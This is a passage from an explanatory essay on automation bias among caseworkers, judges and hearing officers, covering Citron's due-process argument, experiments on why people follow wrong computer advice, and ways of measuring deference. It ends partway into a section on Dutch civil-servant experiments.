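# Automation bias among caseworkers, judges and hearing officers, and what reduces it

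## What automation bias is and why it matters for due process

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the output. Aviation researchers did much of the early work on it. Lawyers took an interest once government agencies began giving scores, flags or draft decisions to the officials who decide individual cases. The official usually still makes the final decision, and the person affected depends on that official to notice when the computer is wrong.

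*Technological Due Process* (Danielle Citron, 2008) gives an example from Colorado. A sixty-year-old woman on food stamps tells an eligibility worker that she lost her apartment, slept at her sister's for two weeks and now lives on the streets. Under federal law, a person staying in someone else's home for up to ninety days can count as homeless, and homeless people can receive a larger allotment. The worker picks the woman's living situation from a list on the screen and answers a question about whether she is a "beggar". The program returns a benefit amount and a finding that she is not homeless, which the worker adopts.

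Citron invented the woman, but the software (the Colorado Benefits Management System, launched in September 2004) and its question about beggars were real. No federal or state policy called for that question. The wrong finding could have come from how the worker recorded the stay with the sister, from a programmer's error in coding the homelessness rule, or from the answer to the beggar question. Neither the woman nor the worker could tell which. Even to notice the mistake, the worker would have had to know the ninety-day rule and compare it with what the screen showed.

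### Automation bias and its neighbours

A decision aid, such as Colorado's software, gives an official a score, flag, draft or recommendation but leaves the decision to the official. Departing from the finding would have been an override. By adopting it, the worker made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the computer. In an omission error, the official misses a problem because the computer did not flag it. For example, a caseworker never raises emergency help because no prompt for it appears. Omission errors leave less of a trace than commission errors.

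Citron took her definition from the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who described automation bias in an aviation journal in 2000 as the "use of automation as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so on this definition the fault lies in how the official reached the answer. A worker who copies the computer's answer without checking it shows automation bias even when the answer is right, though the harm comes when it is wrong.

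Automation bias is distinct from three related ideas. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring. A supervisor who stops sampling cases because the software has run smoothly for a year is complacent, even though she has not yet followed any bad advice. Anchoring is the pull of a first number on a later judgment, whoever supplied the number. A judge may drift towards a prosecutor's bail figure as easily as towards a risk score, so a drift towards the score does not by itself show that the judge gave it extra weight because it came from a computer. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give advice less weight because it comes from a computer.

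Justified reliance on a program is not a bias. If a program gets 95 eligibility decisions in 100 right and a caseworker working alone gets 85, the caseworker will make fewer mistakes by always following the program. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the well-documented errors and biases of human administrators and advise agencies to ask whether a tool is likely to outperform the status quo. Citron accepts a version of this argument, favouring well-built automation where consistency matters more than discretion, and where human prejudice is a bigger danger than automation bias.

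That defence is weaker at an appeal, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Suppose, for illustration, that the program is wrong in 50 of 1,000 refusals. If 40 of the 50 people wrongly refused ask for a hearing, and 60 of the 950 rightly refused do, the program is wrong in 40 per cent of the cases heard, compared with 5 per cent of all refusals. An official at the hearing who trusts the program as much as the caseworker reasonably did will trust it far too much.

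Trusting the system's advice less does not solve the problem either. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that an official follows, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that the official rejects. An official who becomes suspicious of all advice replaces over-reliance with under-reliance. Claimants need officials who can tell wrong advice from right, an ability called error detection.

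How much opportunity people have to catch errors depends on their job. Caseworkers are the first to handle individual claims or clients, and in benefits offices they decide who qualifies and for how much. Pretrial judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial and on what conditions, sometimes using a score that estimates the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. Child-welfare screeners decide whether the agency investigates a reported concern. Hearing officers hear people's challenges to agency decisions and decide them on the evidence. They are the only ones of the four whose whole job is to correct someone else's decisions, which is why Citron's argument depends on their role.

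### What procedural due process requires

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth bars the states from doing so. Property includes benefits that a statute grants, such as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Procedural due process is the part of the guarantee that governs how officials reach a decision. Its core requirements are notice, a chance to be heard and an impartial decision-maker.

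Notice must tell people what the agency intends to do and why, clearly enough that they can respond. The kind of hearing required varies more. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that before the state ends welfare recipients' benefits, it must give them an evidentiary hearing where they can present evidence and cross-examine adverse witnesses. Six years later the Court declined to extend that rule to disability benefits, and American courts still use the test it announced then to decide how much procedure a person is owed.

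The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had reviewed Eldridge's disability benefits, gathered reports from his doctor and an independent medical consultant, and concluded that his disability had ceased. He disputed one characterisation of his condition in a letter. The agency stopped his payments, and he sued for a hearing before termination. He won in two lower courts and lost in the Supreme Court, which told judges to weigh three things:

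1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra procedure would take.

On the first point, the Court thought a disabled worker would probably need the money less than a welfare recipient, since eligibility did not depend on poverty. On the second, it trusted the paper file because medical reports were routine and standard, and because the recipient got the agency's reasons and full access to the information behind them before termination. The recipient also still had a right to a hearing afterwards. The Court's reasoning about the file applies to automated decisions only when there is a file that a person can read.

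### Citron's argument

The systems Citron described often had no such file. Colorado's software and its Texas counterpart kept no audit trail, which is a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Consultants who reviewed the Colorado system found that it reported only "Eligibility Denied" and did not show whether the reason was income, living arrangements or something else. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months. The claimant therefore arrives at the hearing without knowing what went wrong.

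A hearing is meant to let an officer with no stake in the matter listen to the claimant, look at the evidence and correct the computer's mistake. But Citron argues that the officer is likely to presume that the computer is right and will be less open to the claimant's objections, especially if the claimant cannot show how the whole eligibility calculation should have gone. An officer who is fair between human witnesses may still favour the computer, in which case the hearing loses most of its value to the claimant.

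Existing law on bias does not remedy automation bias. To disqualify an officer, a party must show a conflict of interest or some other specific reason, according to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, an online account of the case law. A general faith in computers does not qualify. Replacing the officer would not help much either, since the next one probably shares that faith.

An expert who could challenge the program in detail at the hearing might overcome the presumption. But according to Citron, courts applying the *Mathews* test would find the expert too expensive for a case about one person's food stamps. She thinks this calculation would be wrong. The cost of ordinary procedures recurs in every case. For example, if students facing short suspensions had a right to a full hearing, schools would pay for one each time. A software error, however, needs to be found only once, and after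 the programmers correct it, every later case benefits at almost no cost.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the expert costs $50,000, the benefit at stake is worth $3,000, and the testimony cuts the risk of a wrong decision by ten percentage points. In a single case the expected gain is $300, and no court would order the testimony. If the same faulty rule would affect 10,000 future claimants, and the gain is the same for each, the total is $3 million. Citron wants courts to compare the one-off cost with the total benefit across all these cases, with future benefits discounted to present value.

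The revised test depends on the agency acting on what the expert finds, and Colorado was slow to fix a known error. Its software applied unauthorised income limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer, and the problem was not corrected until 2007, although newspapers had reported it in 2005. Her criticism of *Mathews* does not depend on the psychology of hearing officers, though. *Adaptable Due Process*, another law review article, raises a similar doubt for different reasons. It suggests that the *Mathews* factors may need to be reweighed because automated cut-offs are hard to challenge, legal aid has shrunk, and more recipients now have jobs and must miss work to attend a hearing.

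Citron proposed two rules to counter automation bias. Agencies should explicitly warn hearing officers that automated systems make mistakes and train them about this bias. Officers should explain in detail any reliance on the computer, naming the computer-generated facts or legal findings they used. She also said software should routinely produce audit trails, partly to make notices meaningful and partly so that officers can see and check each step.

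She compared the training and the explanations to cautionary instructions to a jury. Courts already exclude unreliable expert testimony for fear that jurors will defer to anything that looks like science, and a warning is a much milder step. She anticipated the objection that judges do not normally inquire into a decision-maker's mind, and answered that the rules apply to every officer alike, so nobody has to examine how a particular one thinks.

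### The evidence she had

Citron based her claim that people defer to computers mostly on human-factors research, the study of how people operate machines. Besides the aviation article, she cited work on interface design and on trust in high-risk automated systems, in which researchers reported that operators rely on automation even when they suspect a malfunction. She also cited an Australian ombudsman's speech and a magazine article on government computing, which were more relevant to public offices. She reported no study of hearing officers, but extended the finding from operators to them, appropriately writing only that officers "likely" have the bias. The abstract of a talk she gave at Princeton the next year, *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2009), is even more cautious, stating that research "suggests" a hearing officer's check will have limited value.

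Citron's evidence from public administration was the failure of benefits systems. Programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits software between September 2004 and April 2007. The state's food-stamp error rate rose from about 2.93 per cent before the launch to 7.42 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48 per cent. Eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions throughout, and Citron took the large number of errors as a strong sign that human review added little.

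It did add little, but the figures do not show that deference was the reason. Her own footnotes contain evidence against that explanation. Colorado's workers entered fictitious data to get around errors they had spotted, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Workers who do this do not believe the program is infallible. Many workers also objected to the beggar question. In Florida, the online application gave relatives caring for a child no way to apply for benefits on the child's behalf, and eligibility workers could not overrule it. Some errors surely got through because workers trusted the screen, and others because workers could not see the rule or could not change the result, but an error rate does not separate these causes.

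The same difficulty affects Citron's most striking case. The federal system for tracing parents who owe child support matched the wrong man to a $206,000 debt, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince a California district attorney's office of the mistake. Citron says that problems like his "may" come from a belief that the computer cannot err. They may equally come from an office that is slow to admit any error, whether a person or a computer made it.

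She had less evidence for the remedies, and none of it involved a benefits office or a hearing room. For training, she relied chiefly on the same aviation article, for the finding that people who learn about automation bias scrutinise a system's suggestions more closely. She also pointed to workshops that had taught federal judges about scientific method. For written explanations, she cited only a reference work on interface design, which reported fewer instances of bias when operators had to account for their reliance on the system.

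Her argument therefore depends on two empirical questions that she could not settle in 2008. The first is whether caseworkers, judges, screeners and hearing officers defer to the computer when it is wrong. The second is whether, if they do, training makes them better at catching its mistakes or only more reluctant to agree with it.

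## Why people follow wrong advice from a computer

People can accept wrong advice from a computer for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, telling caseworkers that the program makes mistakes helps those who did not know, but does little for a caseworker who already knows and has five minutes for each file. Psychologists have tested some of the causes in experiments, mainly with students, pilots and paid online workers. Causes that lie in how managers run an office have had far less testing.

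### Saving effort

Accepting a computer's recommendation takes almost no work compared with checking it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or they passed a marker on the map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

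Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

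The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that people without the aid did better, but that was true only for the events where the aid failed. An office that tracked only its total accuracy would count such a tool as a success and might never notice the new kind of error.

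The students could have followed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear plant. In each, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and the students knew how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the three averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so students who were given both readings showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges, though this was inferred from a different and much easier task.

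A rival explanation is that people prefer acting to doing nothing. In the car and nuclear scenarios, students tended to favour whichever source called for action, sometimes even when it was the less reliable one. The simulator's aid also usually called for action, while the gauges indicated that none was needed, so some of the 65 per cent may reflect this preference. If officials share it, they may follow a fraud flag more readily than a message that all is well.

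In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues varied how much effort it took to correct an error. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and deliberately made some of them wrong. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

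The workers who had to type made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures (over-reliance) but rejected fewer right ones (under-reliance). Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the other group, and a fuller statistical model found no difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that effort discourages correction. The experiment does support that claim, but the extra step made people less likely to object without making them less accurate, and Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak. They also point out that survey researchers have long seen the same behaviour, so it is not unique to work with computers.

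Studies of students and online workers probably exaggerate the role of saving effort, because these participants have little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in three studies that gave experts a task from their own job, and none in four others of that kind. But seven studies are not many, and caseworkers with a hundred open files also have reason to save effort.

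### Believing that the computer knows better

Some researchers put more weight on the computer's perceived authority. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) regard people who never consult the contrary evidence as negligent, and people who see it but follow the computer anyway as deferring to the machine.

In a simulator study, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, whereas only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Automation made a difference, but the study does not show that pilots complied because they saw the computer as an authority. They may have relied on the automated checklist because it saved them work.

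Skitka's results are evidence against the idea that people generally follow a computer's wrong advice because they see it as an authority. Students in her simulator followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, believing its instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. But the students differed widely, which her averages don't show. In the aircraft scenario they fell into two clusters, one favouring the computer and the other the gauges.

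Beck and colleagues found a similar division among 1,230 of their workers, who had completed a survey on attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Those with favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong figures, and attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographic traits. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

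Jovchevski and colleagues describe a pattern in Skitka's work that helps to reconcile these findings. When contrary evidence was easy to see, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether people followed its advice. This belief mattered much less when people had to look for the evidence. A caseworker who has to request a file may therefore make mistakes mostly because they don't request it. A hearing officer already has the claimant's documents, so belief in the computer is a more plausible cause of her errors.

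### Divided attention

Officials rarely do one thing at a time. A screener may read a risk score while talking to a caller and typing notes. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Researchers had usually treated these as separate problems, but the review explained both in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. On this account, a person who trusts the software no more than it deserves may still miss its mistakes because she is attending to something else.

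According to a summary by Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. A systematic review by Goddard and colleagues (2012), written with doctors' decision software in mind, lists workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that make the bias more likely.

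Automation bias does not require a heavy workload. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found it in people doing a single task, such as reading heart traces. Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the errors were larger under pressure.

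That 7 per cent understates over-reliance because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. The researchers also had too little usable data to run their planned statistical tests, so the comparison under time pressure is only descriptive.

### Shifted responsibility

A person who shares a decision with a computer may feel that the computer is partly responsible for it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls the resulting distance a "moral buffer". Her main example is a missile that an operator can launch from more than 1,000 miles away and redirect on a screen. She also draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70 per cent of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, against 35 per cent when the person was out of sight. Caseworkers who see only a claimant's number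 and a recommended outcome are also distant from the consequences. However, Cummings argues by analogy, and Milgram's experiments measured the effect of distance rather than the effect of computers.

Direct measurements of how responsible people feel partly support her. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, software offered them six, four, two or one of the possible responses. In the last round, every response led to a crash. People given one option felt less morally responsible than the others, but people given two felt as responsible as those given six.

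This evidence suggests that an official who can accept or reject a recommendation will still feel responsible, because she has two options. Faas and colleagues add that the choice must be real. An official may not feel she has a choice if overriding the recommendation takes three signatures and a week.

Their experiment also did not test whether people who feel less responsible follow more wrong advice. Skitka did find that students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors. But she asked them afterwards, and relying on the aid may have led them to describe it that way.

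### Learned trust

A long run of correct outputs makes checking seem pointless. Suppose a program is wrong in one case out of 200 and a proper check takes fifteen minutes. An official who checks every case will spend, on average, 50 hours for each error she finds. Most of her checks will find nothing wrong, so she may come to see them as unnecessary and stop, even if she is neither lazy nor credulous.

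Experimental evidence on how quickly people come to trust a system is mixed. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, which had no effect on how workers treated the next seven. They cite an earlier experiment that found the opposite: people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Three suggestions are also a poor substitute for a year of routine cases. Professional experience may be a closer comparison, and Jovchevski and colleagues report that in one simulator study the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. But experience changes more than trust, so this evidence is also only suggestive.

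### Being unable to see the mistake

People follow some wrong advice because they lack the knowledge to recognise it. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught 82 per cent of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 per cent of the mistakes in applying a definition, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Benefits law has many such definitions, including the ninety-day rule on homelessness.

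To catch a computer's mistakes, officials need access to the underlying data as well as knowledge of the rules. If the computer shows only "Eligibility Denied", as in Colorado, even an expert in food-stamp law may accept a result she doubts.

### Targets and blame

Laboratory experiments leave out most of what discourages caseworkers from disagreeing with a program in an office. If managers count closed cases, each check a caseworker makes lowers her count. She can also blame the program if she follows wrong advice, but not if she wrongly approves a claim against its advice. Even a caseworker with excellent judgment may then agree with the program whenever she is unsure.

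Time limits can make review impossible in practice. According to Cummings, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. The distinction helps in assigning fault, although a claimant loses the benefit whatever the cause of the error.

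None of the experiments above varied a caseload target, the blame for an override or an official's access to the file. The evidence for these causes comes mostly from interviews with staff, audits and case records. Interviews can reveal pressures that no written policy mentions, but they cannot show how many wrong decisions those pressures produce. People also cannot reliably report their own reasoning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message, and afterwards wrote that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots "remembered" warning signs that had not been there.

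### Which remedies could reach which causes

Training can teach caseworkers the rules that the software applies and the kinds of case it gets wrong, and it might correct an exaggerated belief in the computer's abilities. But it cannot give them more time or access to files they aren't allowed to open.

When incentives lead officials to follow wrong advice, the remedy is procedural rules, including rules about what managers count and who is accountable for a mistake. But a rule that requires written reasons only for overrides makes disagreeing take more effort, much as the typing step did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. It could make officials agree more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

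Interface design is the more promising remedy for problems of attention and effort. Skitka's students showed no general preference for the computer once the competing evidence was in front of them, which is a reason to put the pay slip or medical report beside the recommendation. Goddard and colleagues list other options, such as moving the advice elsewhere on the screen or replacing the recommendation with information. Learned trust is harder to reduce because accurate software keeps reinforcing it. Beck and colleagues suggest that researchers plant known errors throughout a task to see whether reviewers notice them, and an agency could do the same with test cases. If the system keeps no record of its reasons, the agency has to create one before any of these remedies can help much.

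## How deference is measured

The easiest measure for an agency to collect is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the recommendation. The override rate is the share in which it doesn't. An agency needs only stored recommendations and decisions to calculate both. Neither rate takes into account who was right, so they are weak evidence of whether officials catch mistakes.

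### Right advice and wrong advice

To find out whether officials catch mistakes, researchers need the right answer to each case. They can then calculate two further rates:

- Agreement rate = P(follow) = recommendations followed ÷ all recommendations
- Over-reliance = P(follow | advice wrong) = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Under-reliance = P(reject | advice right) = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

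P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that".

In an invented example, three officials each decide the same 200 yes-or-no cases with a tool that is right in 160 of them. Official A always follows the tool. Official B rejects 20 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. Official C rejects 8 right recommendations and 32 wrong ones.

| Official | Override rate | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
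|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
| C | 20% | 92% | 20% | 5% |

An override rate cannot show whether oversight works. Officials B and C have the same override rate, but B makes 40 mistakes and C makes 16. An official who overrides 40 of these 200 recommendations could have any accuracy from 60 per cent (if all 40 of those recommendations were right) to 100 per cent (if all 40 were wrong).

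Accuracy alone is not enough to measure deference either. A and B both make 40 mistakes, but B corrects 20 of the tool's errors and adds 20 of her own, so their mistakes affect different people. When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, such as how much benefit to award, an official can also reject a wrong recommendation and still get the answer wrong.

For amounts, researchers can use a measure called weight of advice:

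Weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

A caseworker who first works out a benefit of $200, sees a recommendation of $300 and settles on $275 has a weight of advice of 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75. Ignoring the advice scores 0, and adopting it completely scores 1. The formula does not include the correct amount, so a high score can be good or bad. An average of 0.5 can come from an office where half the staff adopt every recommendation and the other half ignore them all.

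Researchers do not always count the same cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used over-reliance and under-reliance much as defined above, and another ten looked only at cases where the person's first judgment differed from the advice. Suppose a caseworker thinks a claimant is ineligible, the program agrees, and both are wrong. This counts as over-reliance under the first approach but is left out under the second, because the advice changed nothing. Two studies can therefore report very different percentages for the same behaviour.

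### Error detection and readiness to agree

An official can follow less wrong advice by getting better at recognising it, or just by rejecting more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives each of these its own number. Let H be the share of right advice that an official follows and F the share of wrong advice that she follows. Then:

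- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes about 1.64. The value d′ measures how well people detect errors, and c measures their general readiness to agree. A negative c means a person tends to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

In the invented example, B has a d′ of 1.15 and C has a d′ of 2.49, so C is far better at telling wrong advice from right. Their values of c are much closer, at −0.58 and −0.40. An official who chose 40 recommendations to reject by drawing lots would have a d′ of about zero, despite the same override rate. The formulas give no usable value for A because z is infinite at 100 per cent, but she treats right and wrong advice identically, so she detects no errors.

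Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these formulas to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong. Those two averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong, but they mostly stuck with their own answer, which is the opposite of automation bias.

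Whether participants should have agreed with the AI more often depends on how accurate it was. In one of the datasets, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent. Following more of its advice would have helped them even if they had become no better at spotting its errors. But agreeing more often would be a bad policy for a hearing officer if the program is wrong in a large share of the cases that reach her.

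*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the distinction between sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) to the human oversight that legislation requires for high-risk systems. A rule that only makes overseers more suspicious changes how readily they reject the system's outputs (c), but the people affected need overseers who are better at telling right outputs from wrong ones (a higher d′).

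Signal detection can also measure how much evidence officials want before deciding against someone. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement figures can hide a change in this threshold. Suppose an office makes 10 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful payments in every 100 claims. After it introduces a fraud tool, it makes 18 wrongful refusals and 2 wrongful payments. Its accuracy is still 80 per cent, but nearly twice as many people are wrongly refused benefits.

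Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of over-reliance as accepting a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. If a recommendation is 90 per cent likely to be right, given everything in the file, an official who accepts it has decided sensibly even if it proves wrong. They propose comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and draws the right conclusions from it. On their definition, an official over-relies if, when the advice conflicts with her own judgment, she follows it more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

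Researchers then divide an official's shortfall into the part that comes from following advice too often or too rarely and the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an ideal decision-maker could get all 200 of the invented cases right, which would mean rejecting 40 recommendations. B also rejects 40, so her whole shortfall comes from rejecting the wrong ones. A's equally large shortfall comes entirely from following the tool too often. A warning that the tool makes mistakes might help A, whereas B needs to know which recommendations to doubt. This method is hard to use outside an experiment because researchers must know the official's own judgment and estimate how well anyone could have done with the same file.

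### Finding out what the advice changed

An official whose decision matches a wrong recommendation may have reached the same answer without it. In the datasets they used, Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was wrong and one person, working without advice, disagreed with it. A second person, who had also not seen the AI's answer, gave the AI's wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. To measure deference, researchers therefore need something to compare the official's decision with.

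Researchers can compare people who see the advice with a group that doesn't, like the students without the aid in Skitka's flight simulator. Berger and colleagues use such groups to estimate how often people change their minds. If 40 of 100 unaided officials disagree with a recommendation, but only 30 of 100 who see it disagree, the advice has apparently changed the minds of ten of the 40 who would otherwise have disagreed, or a quarter. This is an average for the group and doesn't show which officials changed their minds. Berger and colleagues also count any movement away from the advice as zero, so their estimate misses people who reject an answer because a computer gave it.

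Researchers can instead ask the same person for an answer before and after they see advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced quiz players (23 people in all) agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer, so the researchers could see exactly when a team switched. They put under-reliance at 3.9 per cent and over-reliance at 1.7 per cent, but under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer. Advice can entrench a mistake as well as cause one, and counting only switches to wrong answers would miss this effect.

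Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's recommendation may also change the behaviour researchers are trying to measure. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* reports that people rely on an AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view. An experiment that records a first judgment may therefore underestimate deference in an office where the AI's score appears as soon as the official opens the file.

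Neither comparison shows whether people defer because the advice comes from a computer, since they also change their minds when a colleague disagrees. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same advice but telling some of them that it came from a human expert. One of the skin-cancer studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed used a similar design. It randomly assigned dermatologists to be told that their advice came from either an AI or a group of peers. If officials follow the advice equally often whichever source they are told, they may still defer too much, but a warning about computers would address the wrong problem.

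Researchers can also make the advice wrong at random. A real tool tends to make mistakes in difficult cases, where officials would also struggle alone, so comparing its right and wrong recommendations mixes the effect of the advice with the difficulty of the case. If researchers randomly show officials either a right or a wrong recommendation for the same file, any difference in their decisions beyond chance comes from the advice. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, since an absurd recommendation is easy to reject. Researchers cannot ethically do this to real claimants or defendants, so they usually have to use hypothetical or closed files.

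### What case records lack

Records from real offices avoid the artificiality of an experiment, but they usually lack two facts that these measures need. The first is the official's unaided judgment, which is missing because she saw the recommendation before she decided. The second is the correct answer. In a benefits case, an expert can sometimes determine it by checking the file against the rules, if the file is complete. When a judge has detained a defendant, however, no file shows what he would have done if released.

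An official's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe, which is known as the selective-labels problem. They learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases that defendant. In child welfare, they can observe how a child fares at home only if the child stays there. If an agency removes a child because of a high risk score, nobody learns whether the score was wrong.

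Suppose a tool labels 100 defendants high-risk, and a judge detains 70 and releases 30. Six of the 30, or 20 per cent, miss a court date. That rate may not apply to the whole group, because the judge may have released those 30 for a reason the data do not record, such as a relative in the courtroom who promised to bring the defendant back. If all 100 had been released, the share missing court could have been anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of the 70 detained defendants missed it, to 76 per cent, if all of them did. The records alone therefore cannot show how often the judge was right to follow the tool.

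Random assignment of cases helps a little with missing outcomes. If a court assigns similar defendants to strict and lenient judges, the lenient judges' records include outcomes for some people whom the strict judges would have detained. They don't include outcomes for defendants whom every judge would detain. Benefits appeals are selective too, since they can reveal a mistake only if the person who was refused benefits appeals.

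An agency can avoid some of these gaps by testing its officials on files with known answers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such tests with checklists covering, for example, whether the overseer has had training or has a stop button. Checklists are cheap but do not establish that anyone catches errors. Tests can establish this, at least for the office and system concerned, but they take money and expertise, and the agency may have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. They also need an agreed right answer, and there is not always one when the question is whether a decision was fair.

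### Lay participants and experts

Most experiments test people who do not do the job being studied. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and only 12 of the 41 papers in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* tested the system's intended expert users.

That survey suggests that the choice of participants affects the result. Five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited experts but gave them a task from outside their work. The studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker bias or none. The count is a little unreliable, because the survey reports nine studies with bias but its groups of them add up to ten.

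Task difficulty may be part of the explanation, along with expertise. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict something, which is harder than checking a fact about the present. Pretrial judges and child-welfare screeners make predictions every day, so the reassuring results may apply less to them than to an official checking a claimant's income.

Experts may also follow wrong advice less often because they trust their own judgment more, even if they are no better at recognising mistakes. In Gor and colleagues' tournament, the stronger teams were especially likely to keep a wrong answer after one AI had agreed with it. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how strong and weak performers used advice. A study of officials therefore has to report how much correct advice they rejected as well as how much wrong advice they followed.

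## When civil servants reject advice and when they follow it selectively

A few experiments have tested officials instead of students or online workers, and found less deference to computers than aviation research would suggest. In the largest, Dutch civil servants followed a score less often when they thought an algorithm had produced it. These experiments point to a different risk, selective adherence, in which officials follow advice more often when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned.

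### A score against a written evaluation

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school that had three teachers on trial contracts and could keep only two. Each participant had to choose which teacher would lose her job. The first two experiments used ordinary citizens, because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The third used civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other bodies.

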